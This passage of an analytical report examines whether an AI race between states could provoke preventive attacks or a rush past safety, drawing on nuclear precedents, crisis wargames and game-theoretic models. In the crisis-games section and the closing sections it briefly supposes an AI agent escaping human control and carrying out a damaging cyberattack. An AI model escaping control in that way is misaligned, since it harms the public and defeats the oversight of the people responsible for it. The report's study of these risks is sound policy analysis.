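Uncertainty can also frighten a government, because the worst case remains possible. Whether the government then attacks depends largely on what it would gain by waiting. Suppose it thinks *q* is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, which averages 0.5. As before, *L* is 40 and *s* is 0.5, and an attack would cost 8. Attacking now has an expected benefit of 10, for a net gain of 2.

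Now suppose the state could wait six months and learn which figure was right. If *q* was 0.1, it would do nothing and avoid a pointless war. If *q* was 0.9, it would attack and gain a net 10. Each is equally likely, so waiting has an expected value of 5, which is better than attacking at once.

This assumes that an attack would still work as well after six months. If the rival used the time to protect its project and the chance of success fell from 0.5 to 0.25, waiting would be worth only 0.5, and the government would do better to attack immediately. With these numbers, waiting is better as long as the later attack has at least a one-in-three chance of success. An uncertain government therefore has reason to wait if it expects to learn more in time to act on it, and reason to attack sooner if it thinks its chance is disappearing.

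Rendall and colleagues think a government would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if it could see that its rival's leading AI systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion. Doubt about its rival's progress would no longer hold it back, and it might believe it had only weeks to act.

### Would faster development be safer?

In her collection with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives. Governments in this "pre-AGI zone" do not know how capable their rivals' systems are, what their rivals intend or what would provoke them. They may assume the worst, as Jervis described, and strike before they fall behind. Kreps concludes that moving through this period quickly, with enough openness for each side to follow the other's progress, could be safer than prolonging it.

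She also thinks that AGI itself could calm relations between states. She treats it more as a forecasting tool than as a weapon. Before imposing sanctions or a blockade, leaders could use it to estimate how the economic damage would spread or whether the other side would respond through a proxy. Governments and companies would build their own simulation systems, but could agree on common assumptions and formats so that rivals could compare results. If two governments had similar forecasts of where a confrontation would lead, they would be less likely to end up in a war that neither wanted.

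Kreps has a moderate degree of openness in mind. Outsiders could see test results, the amount of computing power in use and other signs of progress, but governments would not have to publish their models. She concedes that even this much openness poses a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that discloses its progress could be at a disadvantage if its rival does not.

Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, thinks the speed of development is itself the danger. He points out that companies now often give outside testers days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they sometimes held models back for many months. The editors see that the disagreement depends partly on whether states can be open while racing. Kreps's argument works only if development is both fast and visible, but a government rushing to win has more reason to hide its work.

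A second difficulty is the commitment problem, which better information does not solve. Openness would help if a government feared an American breakthrough that was actually years away. But if two rivals ran the same simulation and agreed that one was about to dominate the other, the weaker one would have stronger grounds for attacking.

The Cold War only partly supports Kreps. She attributes the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 to uncertainty, but they all came after the first atomic bombs, so they are poor evidence that the period before a new weapon arrives is the most dangerous. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In 1961 American satellites showed that it had only a handful, which ended the alarm in Washington. But the Americans then announced their own superiority, and Nikita Khrushchev put missiles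 in Cuba the next year, partly to make up for Soviet weakness. Knowing who was ahead reassured the Americans but gave Khrushchev a reason to gamble.

Kreps's proposal also assumes that governments have time to choose between a fast and a slow path. She wrote in 2025 that full AGI was probably 15 to 30 years away. If research is fully automated by about 2028, as leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect, the ambiguous period will be short anyway, leaving little time to build the shared forecasting systems that are supposed to make the fast path safe.

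### What governments did about nuclear programmes

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent. Several governments have considered using force to stop a rival's research because they believed it would soon produce a weapon that threatened their security.

| Target | What the would-be attacker did | Did the target have nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–54 | The United States debated preventive war and rejected it | From 1949 |
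| China, 1961–64 | The United States studied an attack and did not carry it out | No |
| China, 1969 | The Soviet Union hinted at an attack and did not carry it out | Yes, a few |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel destroyed a reactor | No |
| North Korea, 1994 | The United States prepared plans for a strike, then negotiated | Possibly one or two |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel destroyed a reactor | No |
| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Israel and the United States attacked | No |

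The best test of whether a state would fight to keep a monopoly is the four years when only the United States had atomic bombs. Some American officers and officials wanted to use them before the Soviet Union caught up. When Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly called for a war to compel peace in 1950, the Truman administration disowned the speech, and President Eisenhower's government formally rejected preventive war in 1954. Moral objections played a part, but war would also have been extremely damaging even against a country without the bomb, because America had few bombs at first and the Soviet army might have overrun Western Europe. This precedent is only partly reassuring, since a monopoly on AGI might let its owner attack with less damage to itself.

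The American debate over China's nuclear programme was closer to the present problem, because the United States feared what a hostile government would do with a weapon that was still in development. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified records in a 2000 article, *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. President Kennedy took the danger seriously enough to have his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out in July 1963 whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. American planners considered sabotage, air strikes and a raid by forces from Taiwan.

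At the State Department, Robert Johnson argued that attacking China's nuclear program was not worthwhile. He expected a Chinese nuclear force to be small and useful mainly for deterrence, so it would not change the balance of power in Asia much. President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb a month later. In this report's terms, Robert Johnson had persuaded them that *L* was low.

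American analysts also knew less than they thought. They expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but it used uranium, so an attack on the plutonium plant they were worried about would probably not have prevented the test.

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad before Iraq could start it. Iraq was already fighting Iran and did not retaliate directly. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help. President Bush had declined to bomb it because American intelligence agencies could not confirm that it was part of a weapons programme. Israel did not publicly admit the attack for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate.

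Both raids achieved their immediate aim, but the attack on Iraq may have made the longer-term problem worse. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret and much more determined weapons programme.

The attacks on Iran were larger and set off more fighting. In June 2025 Israel bombed nuclear sites and killed scientists and military commanders, and the United States then struck three nuclear facilities. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire ended the fighting after 12 days. The United States and Israel attacked again within a year, in 2026, because the first attack had not resolved the dispute. Iran's retaliation included bombing Amazon data centres in the Gulf. So the attackers were willing to accept conventional retaliation.

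The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly to stop a nuclear programme that Iraq no longer had. Inspectors in the country at the time had found no evidence that the programme had restarted, but American leaders did not trust the result. A government might be equally unwilling to believe a rival that said it was not automating its AI research.

### What made an attack more likely

A short list of famous cases can mislead because it leaves out the many times that nobody considered an attack. To address this, Sarah Kreps and the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann collected cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of countries without nuclear weapons. Their paper, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), uses statistical models to compare these cases with the pairs of countries in which no attack took place.

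Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a country was more likely to attack another's nuclear programme, or seriously consider it, if the two had fought before, if the country with the programme was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policy interests were far apart. All three would make a government more afraid of what its rival would do with the bomb. Fuhrmann and Kreps counted wartime attacks, such as the Allied operations against heavy water production in Norway during the Second World War and Iraq's bombing of an unfinished Iranian reactor in the 1980s, as well as peacetime ones. A government already at war has much less to lose by bombing one more target.

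The findings are mixed on whether the United States and China would attack each other. Their interests diverge, but they have not fought each other since the Korean War. The effect of autocracy would make an American attack on China more likely than a Chinese attack on America. This fits the concern that the state ahead in AI may be the attacker, if that state is the United States, but a pattern from nuclear programmes is weak evidence about AI.

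The larger problem is that Fuhrmann and Kreps studied only targets without nuclear weapons. That suited their question, since a state attacks a weapons programme to prevent it from producing a weapon, but it means their results cannot show how far a nuclear arsenal would protect a rival's AI programme. None of the targets of completed attacks in the table had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and the Soviet Union both considered attacking a nuclear-armed rival, and both held back.

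### How similar is AI?

The United States and China can both retaliate with nuclear weapons, so either is probably less likely to attack the other than past attacks on weaker countries would suggest. How well their nuclear arsenals would survive AI-enabled weapons is a separate question.

In another respect, the record may understate the risk of attack. A Chinese bomb in 1964 could not have let China dominate the United States, and Robert Johnson could reasonably say that his country could live with it. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to end its independence would have a stronger motive to attack than any government in the table, except perhaps Israel's.

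A threat is also harder to recognise in AI than in nuclear technology. A secret reactor in the desert with no power lines has few innocent explanations, whereas commercial and military AI research can look the same from outside. This ambiguity should make governments slower to attack, but it also makes it harder for a country with peaceful intentions to prove them.

Rendall and colleagues mention the Cuban missile crisis as a reason not to be complacent. The United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to prevent an unfavourable shift in power. Yet Kennedy chose a naval blockade over the air strike several of his advisers wanted, and he ended the crisis partly by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. The crisis suggests that a frightened government will take large risks but may also look for the least violent action that could work.

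Nuclear-armed countries have also fought limited battles. India and Pakistan did so in 1999 and again in May 2025, when each struck targets inside the other's territory. Their nuclear weapons did not prevent the fighting, although fear of them probably helped to end it. A limited attack on an AI project is therefore easier to imagine than a full-scale war, but it could escalate into one.

War might also start over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims as its territory. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. American leaders, for example, might take greater risks to defend the island. Such a war could start without either government deciding to attack the other's AI research.

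### Crisis games

Nobody can observe how governments would behave close to automated AI research, so some researchers ask people to act it out. According to Rich Girven, RAND has run 52 two-hour games based on nine crisis scenarios. The games have taken up more than 1,400 hours of players' time, which implies about 13 players per game. The players include policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders. One person plays the National Security Advisor and leads the others through a crisis.

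*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players who thought that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive American response. This is what Burdette and Demelash would predict, and it suggests that people who disagree about the technology will also disagree about the use of force, even when they have the same facts.

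In another scenario, a damaging cyberattack may have come from an AI agent that has escaped control. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that in four runs, the players' top priority was to find out quickly who or what was responsible so that they could choose the right response. Many also thought that current American capabilities would be inadequate against such an attack. Their caution is encouraging because a government that guessed wrong might retaliate against an innocent country, but such caution depends on having time to investigate.

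Intelligence Rising is a longer game in which the rivals are also players. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), it usually has four teams, representing governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A full game takes four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, one of its creators, says that attempts to make it much shorter have failed, and that he and his colleagues have learned more from games in person than from an online version.

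The people who run the Intelligence Rising game have seen some patterns recur. Teams try to collect researchers, computing power and data. Disruptions to the chip supply slow AI development without stopping it, and they make the situation less stable. If the same were true in reality, a war over Taiwan or an attack on chip factories would be a poor way to prevent AGI, because the conflict would only delay AGI and would make the world more hostile in the meantime.

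These games cannot be used to estimate the probability of war. In RAND's crises, the players advise an American president and respond to events supplied by the scenario, so even a complete count of the attacks they recommended would be weak evidence of how two real governments would react to each other. Players in Intelligence Rising face real opponents, but the designers and facilitators decide how quickly AI improves and what an attack achieves. If the rules make superintelligence decisive, players start with the belief that Burdette and Demelash consider most dangerous.

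It is also unclear whether people are more or less aggressive in a game than they would be in office. Players might be reckless because they do not have to live with the results. But the political scientist Reid Pauly studied records of 26 games that American officials and experts played during the Cold War, and found that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents that had none.

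## Whether shared danger slows the race

Nuclear weapons make governments careful because a nuclear war would ruin the attacker too. An AI system that escaped human control could likewise ruin the country that built it, so one might expect this danger to slow everyone down. Since 2013, researchers have tested that expectation with mathematical models in which competitors trade safety for speed. In some models the prospect of a worse disaster makes competitors more careful, in others it makes no difference, and in one it can make them hurry. These models can show which beliefs would lead a sensible government to slow down, though they can't predict what a government will do.

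### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the oldest of these models. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI is safe. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival builds a safe AI gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0, a team values a rival's safe AI as much as its own, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

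Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D* and chooses safety *s*. The follower can still win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Its AI would then turn out well with a probability of about *s* − *D*, which is also what the attempt is worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s* × (1 − *e*). It therefore cuts its safety when

*s* − *D* > *s* × (1 − *e*),

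which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. A leader that wants to stay in front can afford safety of at most *D*/*e*, or full safety if its lead is at least as large as *e*. The chance of disaster is then 1 − *D*/*e*, the same formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can afford safety of 0.4, so the risk is 60 per cent. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 per cent.

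This can happen without anyone being reckless. If the leader began at full safety, the follower could win with a safety level just below 0.8. The leader would then lower its own safety a little, the follower would lower its safety again, and so on. At *e* = 0.5 they stop when the leader reaches 0.4. The follower could still win by dropping to 0.2, but winning at that level is worth no more to it than the leader's victory.

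Disaster always counts as 0 in this model, but enmity can still reflect how bad it is, because enmity is the gap between winning and losing divided by the gap between winning and disaster. If winning is worth 1, losing 0 and disaster −*X*, then *e* equals 1/(1 + *X*). A leader with a lead of 0.2 runs an 80 per cent risk when disaster is no worse than losing (*X* = 0) and a 60 per cent risk at *X* = 1, and can be completely safe at *X* = 4. Shared danger slows this race because a follower that wins by cutting corners makes disaster more likely than it would have been under the leader.

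More competitors usually make the race more dangerous, since the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If *e* = 1 and capabilities vary evenly between 0 and 1, the average risk is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts effort from safety to speed. It also finds that above a critical market size, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

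### Does it help to know who is ahead?

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. The table applies their formulas to two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *µ*. The higher *µ* is, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners.

| What the teams know | Risk for bitter rivals (*e* = 1, *µ* = 2) | Risk for milder rivals (*e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1) |
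|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about themselves | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 42% |

Teams that know no one's capability, not even their own, cannot tell whether the race is close. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts corners if the follower is close behind. Ignorance does not always bring the risk to zero. For bitter rivals with *µ* = 1, the risk is 50 per cent when teams know nothing and 67 per cent in each of the other cases.

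The higher score always wins in this model, so luck plays no part. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added some luck and got the more hopeful result that public knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge, because two states may discover that they are far apart and compete less. They cite Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

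Public knowledge of each side's progress is still the more dangerous kind when a small lead in performance nearly decides the race. A race to automate AI research could be like that. If so, Kreps's hope that fast and visible progress would calm governments looks doubtful, because two governments that could see they were almost level would have the strongest reason to cut corners on safety.

### When acceleration stops paying

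Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's safety matters. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a race in which the loser's pace matters too. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less attention to risk. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first gets *A*, the second gets *B*, and both lose *c* if either has accelerated.

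Suppose *A* is 10 and *B* is 2. If both countries go at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, and a country that accelerates alone has a 75 per cent chance. The table shows what one country can expect when the danger is small (*c* = 1) and when it is larger (*c* = 3).

| | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| *c* = 1: stay at baseline | 6 | 3 |
| *c* = 1: accelerate | 7 | 5 |
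| *c* = 3: stay at baseline | 6 | 1 |
| *c* = 3: accelerate | 5 | 3 |

At *c* = 1 a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, although both would prefer mutual caution (6) to a mutual race (5). This is a prisoner's dilemma. At *c* = 3 a country that breaks away from a cautious rival gets 5 instead of 6, so mutual caution is stable. In general, accelerating is the better choice in every case when

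(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*,

where *x* is the chance that the slower country still comes first. Here *x* is 0.25, so the switch comes at *c* = 2.

In the right-hand column, where the rival accelerates, a country gains 2 by accelerating too. It would gain the same 2 if *c* were 300, because it suffers the loss *c* either way. A greater danger can therefore keep two cautious countries cautious, but it gives neither a reason to stop accelerating while the other continues.

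*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post, puts the switch in terms of probability. The post assumes that nothing changes if neither side builds superintelligence. If winning is worth *W*, disaster costs *X* and the chance of disaster is *P*, then building against a rival that has paused is a bad bet when

*P* > *W* / (*W* + *X*).

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. The harm of losing to the rival does not affect the threshold, because nobody loses if neither builds.

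The worse it would be for a country to hold back alone, the more trust a pause requires, because less suspicion is enough to make that country race. The same is true in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

Countries can change their pace over time, so Abraham and colleagues also let them choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each country earns something from ordinary AI in the meantime. One way to sustain caution is a grim trigger strategy, in which both countries stay at baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate in every round.

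To see when this works, suppose *c* is still 1, where a single choice would lead to a race, and each country earns 2 per round if both are cautious, 1 if both race, and 3 if it accelerates alone. Compared with a race from the outset, a country that accelerates first gains 2, whether or not AGI arrives in that round. Permanent mutual caution gains 1 by avoiding the danger, plus 1 for every round that passes without AGI. If the chance of AGI arriving is 10 per cent per round, nine such rounds pass on average, so caution gains 10 and cheating only 2. If the chance is 60 per cent, caution gains about 1.7 and the agreement breaks down. With these numbers, the agreement holds as long as the chance is below 50 per cent per round.

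A round is roughly the time a country needs to notice a rival's acceleration and respond. Automated research might make AGI likely to arrive within one round, in which case the threat of a future race would deter nobody. Abraham and colleagues keep the chance of arrival fixed but acknowledge that in practice it may rise as research advances.

### Why a worse disaster might change nothing

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) assumes that two countries are already in a race. Each must decide when to deploy AGI, knowing that the first to deploy takes most or all of the prize and that a failure would ruin both.

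Suppose the prize is worth *V*, deployment costs 10, the AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each country 200. Second place is worth nothing. The expected loss from disaster is 20 per cent of 200, or 40. A country that deploys first can expect 0.8*V* − 40 − 10. A country that waits while its rival deploys can expect −40. Deploying is better than waiting when

0.8*V* − 40 − 10 > −40,

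or when *V* is above 12.5. The 40 appears on both sides and cancels. If the disaster cost 400 instead of 200, both sides would contain an 80 and the threshold would still be 12.5.

Yet a country that deploys at *V* = 12.5 expects to lose heavily. It would break even only at *V* = 62.5, or at 112.5 with the larger disaster. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and the break-even point the "suicide region". At *V* = 30, for example, deploying first brings an expected loss of 26, which a country accepts because being second would bring a loss of 40. A worse disaster widens this range without making any country wait longer to deploy. Nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that does not attack can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike harder to justify.

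At *V* = 30 both countries would be better off if neither deployed, because then neither would lose anything. Tan's comparison leaves out this possibility because it assumes that if one country doesn't deploy, its rival will.

The omission is easier to defend if someone will eventually deploy. Suppose both countries know that the United States will deploy when *V* reaches 62.5. China can expect a payoff of about 0 if it deploys just before then, and −40 if it lets the United States go first. The United States can foresee this and deploy earlier still, and the same reasoning brings the date forward until *V* is 12.5. Both countries can keep waiting only if they believe that neither will ever deploy on its own, or if they agree to share the result. Either condition demands a lot of trust, but this reasoning does not prove that the race must continue.

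When a country distrusts its rival's safety standards, the size of the disaster can matter again, but a larger disaster gives the country more reason to hurry. Suppose it thinks its own AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. Deploying first then lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth 20 when a disaster costs 200. This "saviour premium" is larger than the cost of deployment, so the country would deploy even if the AI itself were worthless. Both countries could reason this way at once, each believing that its own AI was safer.

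Tan also doubts that a limited accident would slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. The formula gives slightly more reason for hope. An accident that lowered both countries' estimate of safety from 80 to 40 per cent would raise the threshold for deployment from 12.5 to 25, since each would be less likely to end up with a working AI. The new threshold would still be far below the break-even point.

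Verification has mixed effects in this model. While neither country is close to AGI, reliable monitoring lets the leader see that it has time to work on safety. Near the end of the race, monitoring may show the trailing country that its rival is about to win, and the trailing country might then deploy an unsafe system of its own as a last resort. Any inspection regime that only reported progress and gave the loser nothing would carry this risk.

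Tan therefore wants to combine verification with an agreement to share the prize. With the numbers above, the second-place country would have to receive about 44 per cent of the prize before competition stopped causing premature deployment. A second remedy is to make the first country post a large bond, which it would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate. But two governments would need an authority that could hold the bond and keep it after a violation, and a country that expected to dominate the world might be willing to lose the money.

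### When one country's caution lowers the risk

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, most of them philosophers, argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a country's own interest. In their model, a country either races, with a 15 per cent chance of disaster if it wins, or pauses to make its AI completely safe. Winning safely is worth 1, losing is worth 0 if the winner takes all, and disaster is worth −*X*. Who wins depends partly on luck.

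Take two equally advanced countries and the fairly low level of uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues use in their main example. A country that races while its rival pauses has an 82 per cent chance of winning. The results then depend on *X*:

- Below about 1.6, both countries race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each does whatever it expects the other to do.
- Above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

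The last result would be impossible in Tan's model. It follows here because a country that pauses still has an 18 per cent chance of winning, and if it wins, its AI is safe. Pausing against a racing rival therefore reduces the chance of disaster from 15 per cent to about 12.3 per cent, but it also reduces the country's chance of winning safely from 42.5 per cent to about 18.2 per cent. Accepting a 24.3-point drop in the chance of winning safely for a 2.7-point drop in the chance of disaster makes sense only if disaster is at least about nine times as bad as winning is good.

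A lead makes the leader more willing to pause, but not the follower. If the leader's advantage is 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 of speed that a country gains by racing, the leader pauses whatever the follower does once *X* exceeds about 1.4. The follower joins only above about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses while the follower keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. Amodei worries about this risk, but here the leader accepts it because it fears disaster more than being overtaken.

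This result is weaker than the word "moratorium" suggests, because when both countries pause in the model, one of them still ends up with a perfectly safe superintelligence. A real moratorium might leave everyone without one for decades. If a mutual pause were worth no more to a country than losing the race, racing against a paused rival would remain attractive until *X* reached about 5.7, rather than 1.6. The blog post's formula gives the same figure at a 15 per cent chance of disaster.

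Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful than they used to. They cite warnings from scientists, American opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries founded after the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Most of this evidence is Western and dates from 2023 to 2025. It shows that governments will spend money to study the danger, but not that they would accept second place to avoid it.

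### Slowing down together

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have written two papers about companies that would rather slow down but fear their rivals will not. They suggest their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that each decide when to stop advancing for good. Only further development is dangerous, so a firm that stops keeps earning profits from what it has already built. A disaster would end those profits for ever. An extra month of progress is worth the risk only if it raises future profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster in that month. If it would raise them by 2 per cent at a 3 per cent risk, even a firm whose rival had stopped would have no reason to continue.

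If each firm can see at once that the other has stopped, both stop by that point at the latest. The first is willing to stop because the second will notice and then want to stop too. If they learn of a stop too slowly, an endless race can become self-enforcing, and disaster is then certain. Fudenberg and Koh find that every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm thinks the other is too likely to keep racing no matter what.

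Better detection does not always help. When firms trust each other only moderately, a moderate improvement reduces what each firm loses by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so neither wants to stop first. Stopping becomes safe again only if detection is much faster.

In the second paper, firms can also slow down, pause and resume. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let safety research advance at a steady rate, and disaster threatens only while the more advanced firm is ahead of it. "Pacing" means developing AI no faster than safety allows. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of full racing speed, *α* the growth in a firm's profits from its own progress at that speed, and *β* the loss from its rival's. Then:

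- Firms cannot keep pacing if the effective yearly risk from racing is below (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*).
- Both pacing and racing are stable between that figure and (1 − *g*) × *α*.
- Above the second figure, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not.

Suppose safety research moves at half of racing speed, a firm's own progress adds 40 per cent a year to its profits, and its rival's progress takes away 20 per cent. Two firms that race together each raise their profits by 20 per cent a year, and two that pace together raise them by 10 per cent, so racing is not worth a risk above 10 per cent a year to either. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up 20 points of growth, so it needs a risk above 20 per cent to justify slowing down. If safety research sped up to three-quarters of racing speed, these cutoffs would fall to 5 and 10 per cent. Money spent on safety research can therefore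 make restraint easier as well as making AI safer.

Secrecy matters most when the risk is in the middle range, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a lead before its rival reacts. Assume again that the risk is constant whenever firms are ahead of safety, and that the discount rate is 30 per cent a year. At an 11 per cent risk, pacing survives only if firms cannot hide their progress for more than about six months. At 15 per cent, the limit is about three years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the time that progress stays hidden.

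These results are more hopeful than Tan's partly because no firm can win outright. A firm that falls behind earns less but stays in business, and its rival's advantage grows gradually. A government that expected a rival's AI to end its independence would not see the race that way.

### Sabotage as the normal state of affairs

In all these models, competitors can only choose how fast or how safely to develop AI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a race in which the United States and China can also sabotage each other. When the two countries choose only once, the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated.

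For example, suppose each country's economy grows by 4 per cent if both cooperate and by 2 per cent if both sabotage each other. If only one sabotages the other, its economy grows by 5 per cent and its victim's by 1 per cent. Sabotage is then the better choice for each country, whatever the other does.

Root finds that competition becomes fiercer and less stable when the model includes "wonder weapons" that follow from an AGI breakthrough, repeated rounds, or the option of striking first. Repeated rounds can sustain caution in Abraham and colleagues' model, so the effect of repetition depends on the model's other assumptions. But when Root includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of AGI to other countries, cooperation to limit AGI's spread becomes possible.

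This is a problem for MAIM, because a threat deters a rival only if the rival can avoid the harm by complying. If sabotage always benefits the attacker, China would attack American AI projects even if the United States held back, so the United States would gain nothing by holding back. Deterrence therefore requires the consequences for the attacker to be serious enough that states do not use sabotage for ordinary economic advantage, but not so serious that they would not use it to stop a bid for dominance. Retaliation and damage to trade might be enough to discourage routine sabotage, but the ease of covert cyberattack makes it more attractive.

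### What could settle the disagreement

Much of the conflict between the models comes from different assumptions about what happens if one side holds back and the other does not.

| Model | What one side's restraint achieves while the other races | Effect of a worse disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The risk depends only on who wins and how careful the winner is | More caution |
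| Abraham and colleagues | It does not reduce the danger | Two cautious countries stay cautious, but a race continues |
| Tan | It does not reduce the danger | No effect, or more haste if each trusts only itself |
| Roussel and colleagues | It reduces the danger slightly | More caution, eventually even against a racing rival |

Researchers could partly check which assumption is closest to the truth by measuring whether Chinese progress slowed when American companies slowed down for six months. If it did, as Kokotajlo expects, American restraint would reduce the danger by more than Tan allows. If Chinese progress continued at the same rate, Tan's model would look more realistic.

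Companies could also measure how much caution slows them down. In Abraham and colleagues' model, mutual caution needs a danger of 2 to be stable if a cautious country has a 25 per cent chance of being first, but only 0.4 if that chance is 45 per cent. Laboratories already know how much time and computing power their safety tests take. The delay before a rival notices a change of pace is also measurable in principle, although results from cooperative companies might be a poor guide to a secret government project.

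The chance of disaster is much harder to establish. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely and have no record of similar events. Experiments can show that a model misbehaves in a test, but not how often a future superintelligence would escape control. The size of the prize is also uncertain, and leaders will have to estimate it before anyone has won it.

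Outsiders cannot directly check how much a government's leaders fear disaster compared with defeat. The leaders' public statements are weak evidence, because a country that wants its rival to slow down has a reason to exaggerate the danger. One sceptical government can be enough to keep both countries racing. Suppose two equally advanced countries face the choice that Roussel and colleagues describe. One thinks disaster would be five times as bad as winning is good, while the other, more sceptical country thinks disaster would be only as bad as winning is good. The sceptic races because its *X* is below 1.6. The worried country would have paused alongside a cautious rival, but its *X* is below 8.9, so it races as well.

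## Whether the first state would gain a decisive advantage

Tan's model produces a ruinous race partly because second place in it is worth nothing. Whether that would be true of automated AI research depends on four claims, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. AI systems that take over AI research make it much faster.
2. Faster research puts the leading country much further ahead.
3. The leader turns its better AI into military power before anyone catches up.
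4. That power protects the leader from nuclear retaliation.

If each claim had a 60 per cent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true would be about 13 per cent. But some of the claims are more doubtful than others. Researchers have begun to measure the speed-up, while the claim about nuclear retaliation concerns weapons that nobody has built.

### How far automation has gone

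The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing researchers and studying internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

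Outsiders cannot fully check these figures. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The speed-up falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might.

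Doubling the pace of AI progress takes a great deal of extra research, though it is far less than the tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine. AI improves through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's figure to estimate how much faster algorithms would have to improve. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double. She uses a range of two to three times to allow for doubt about AI's share of the speed-up.

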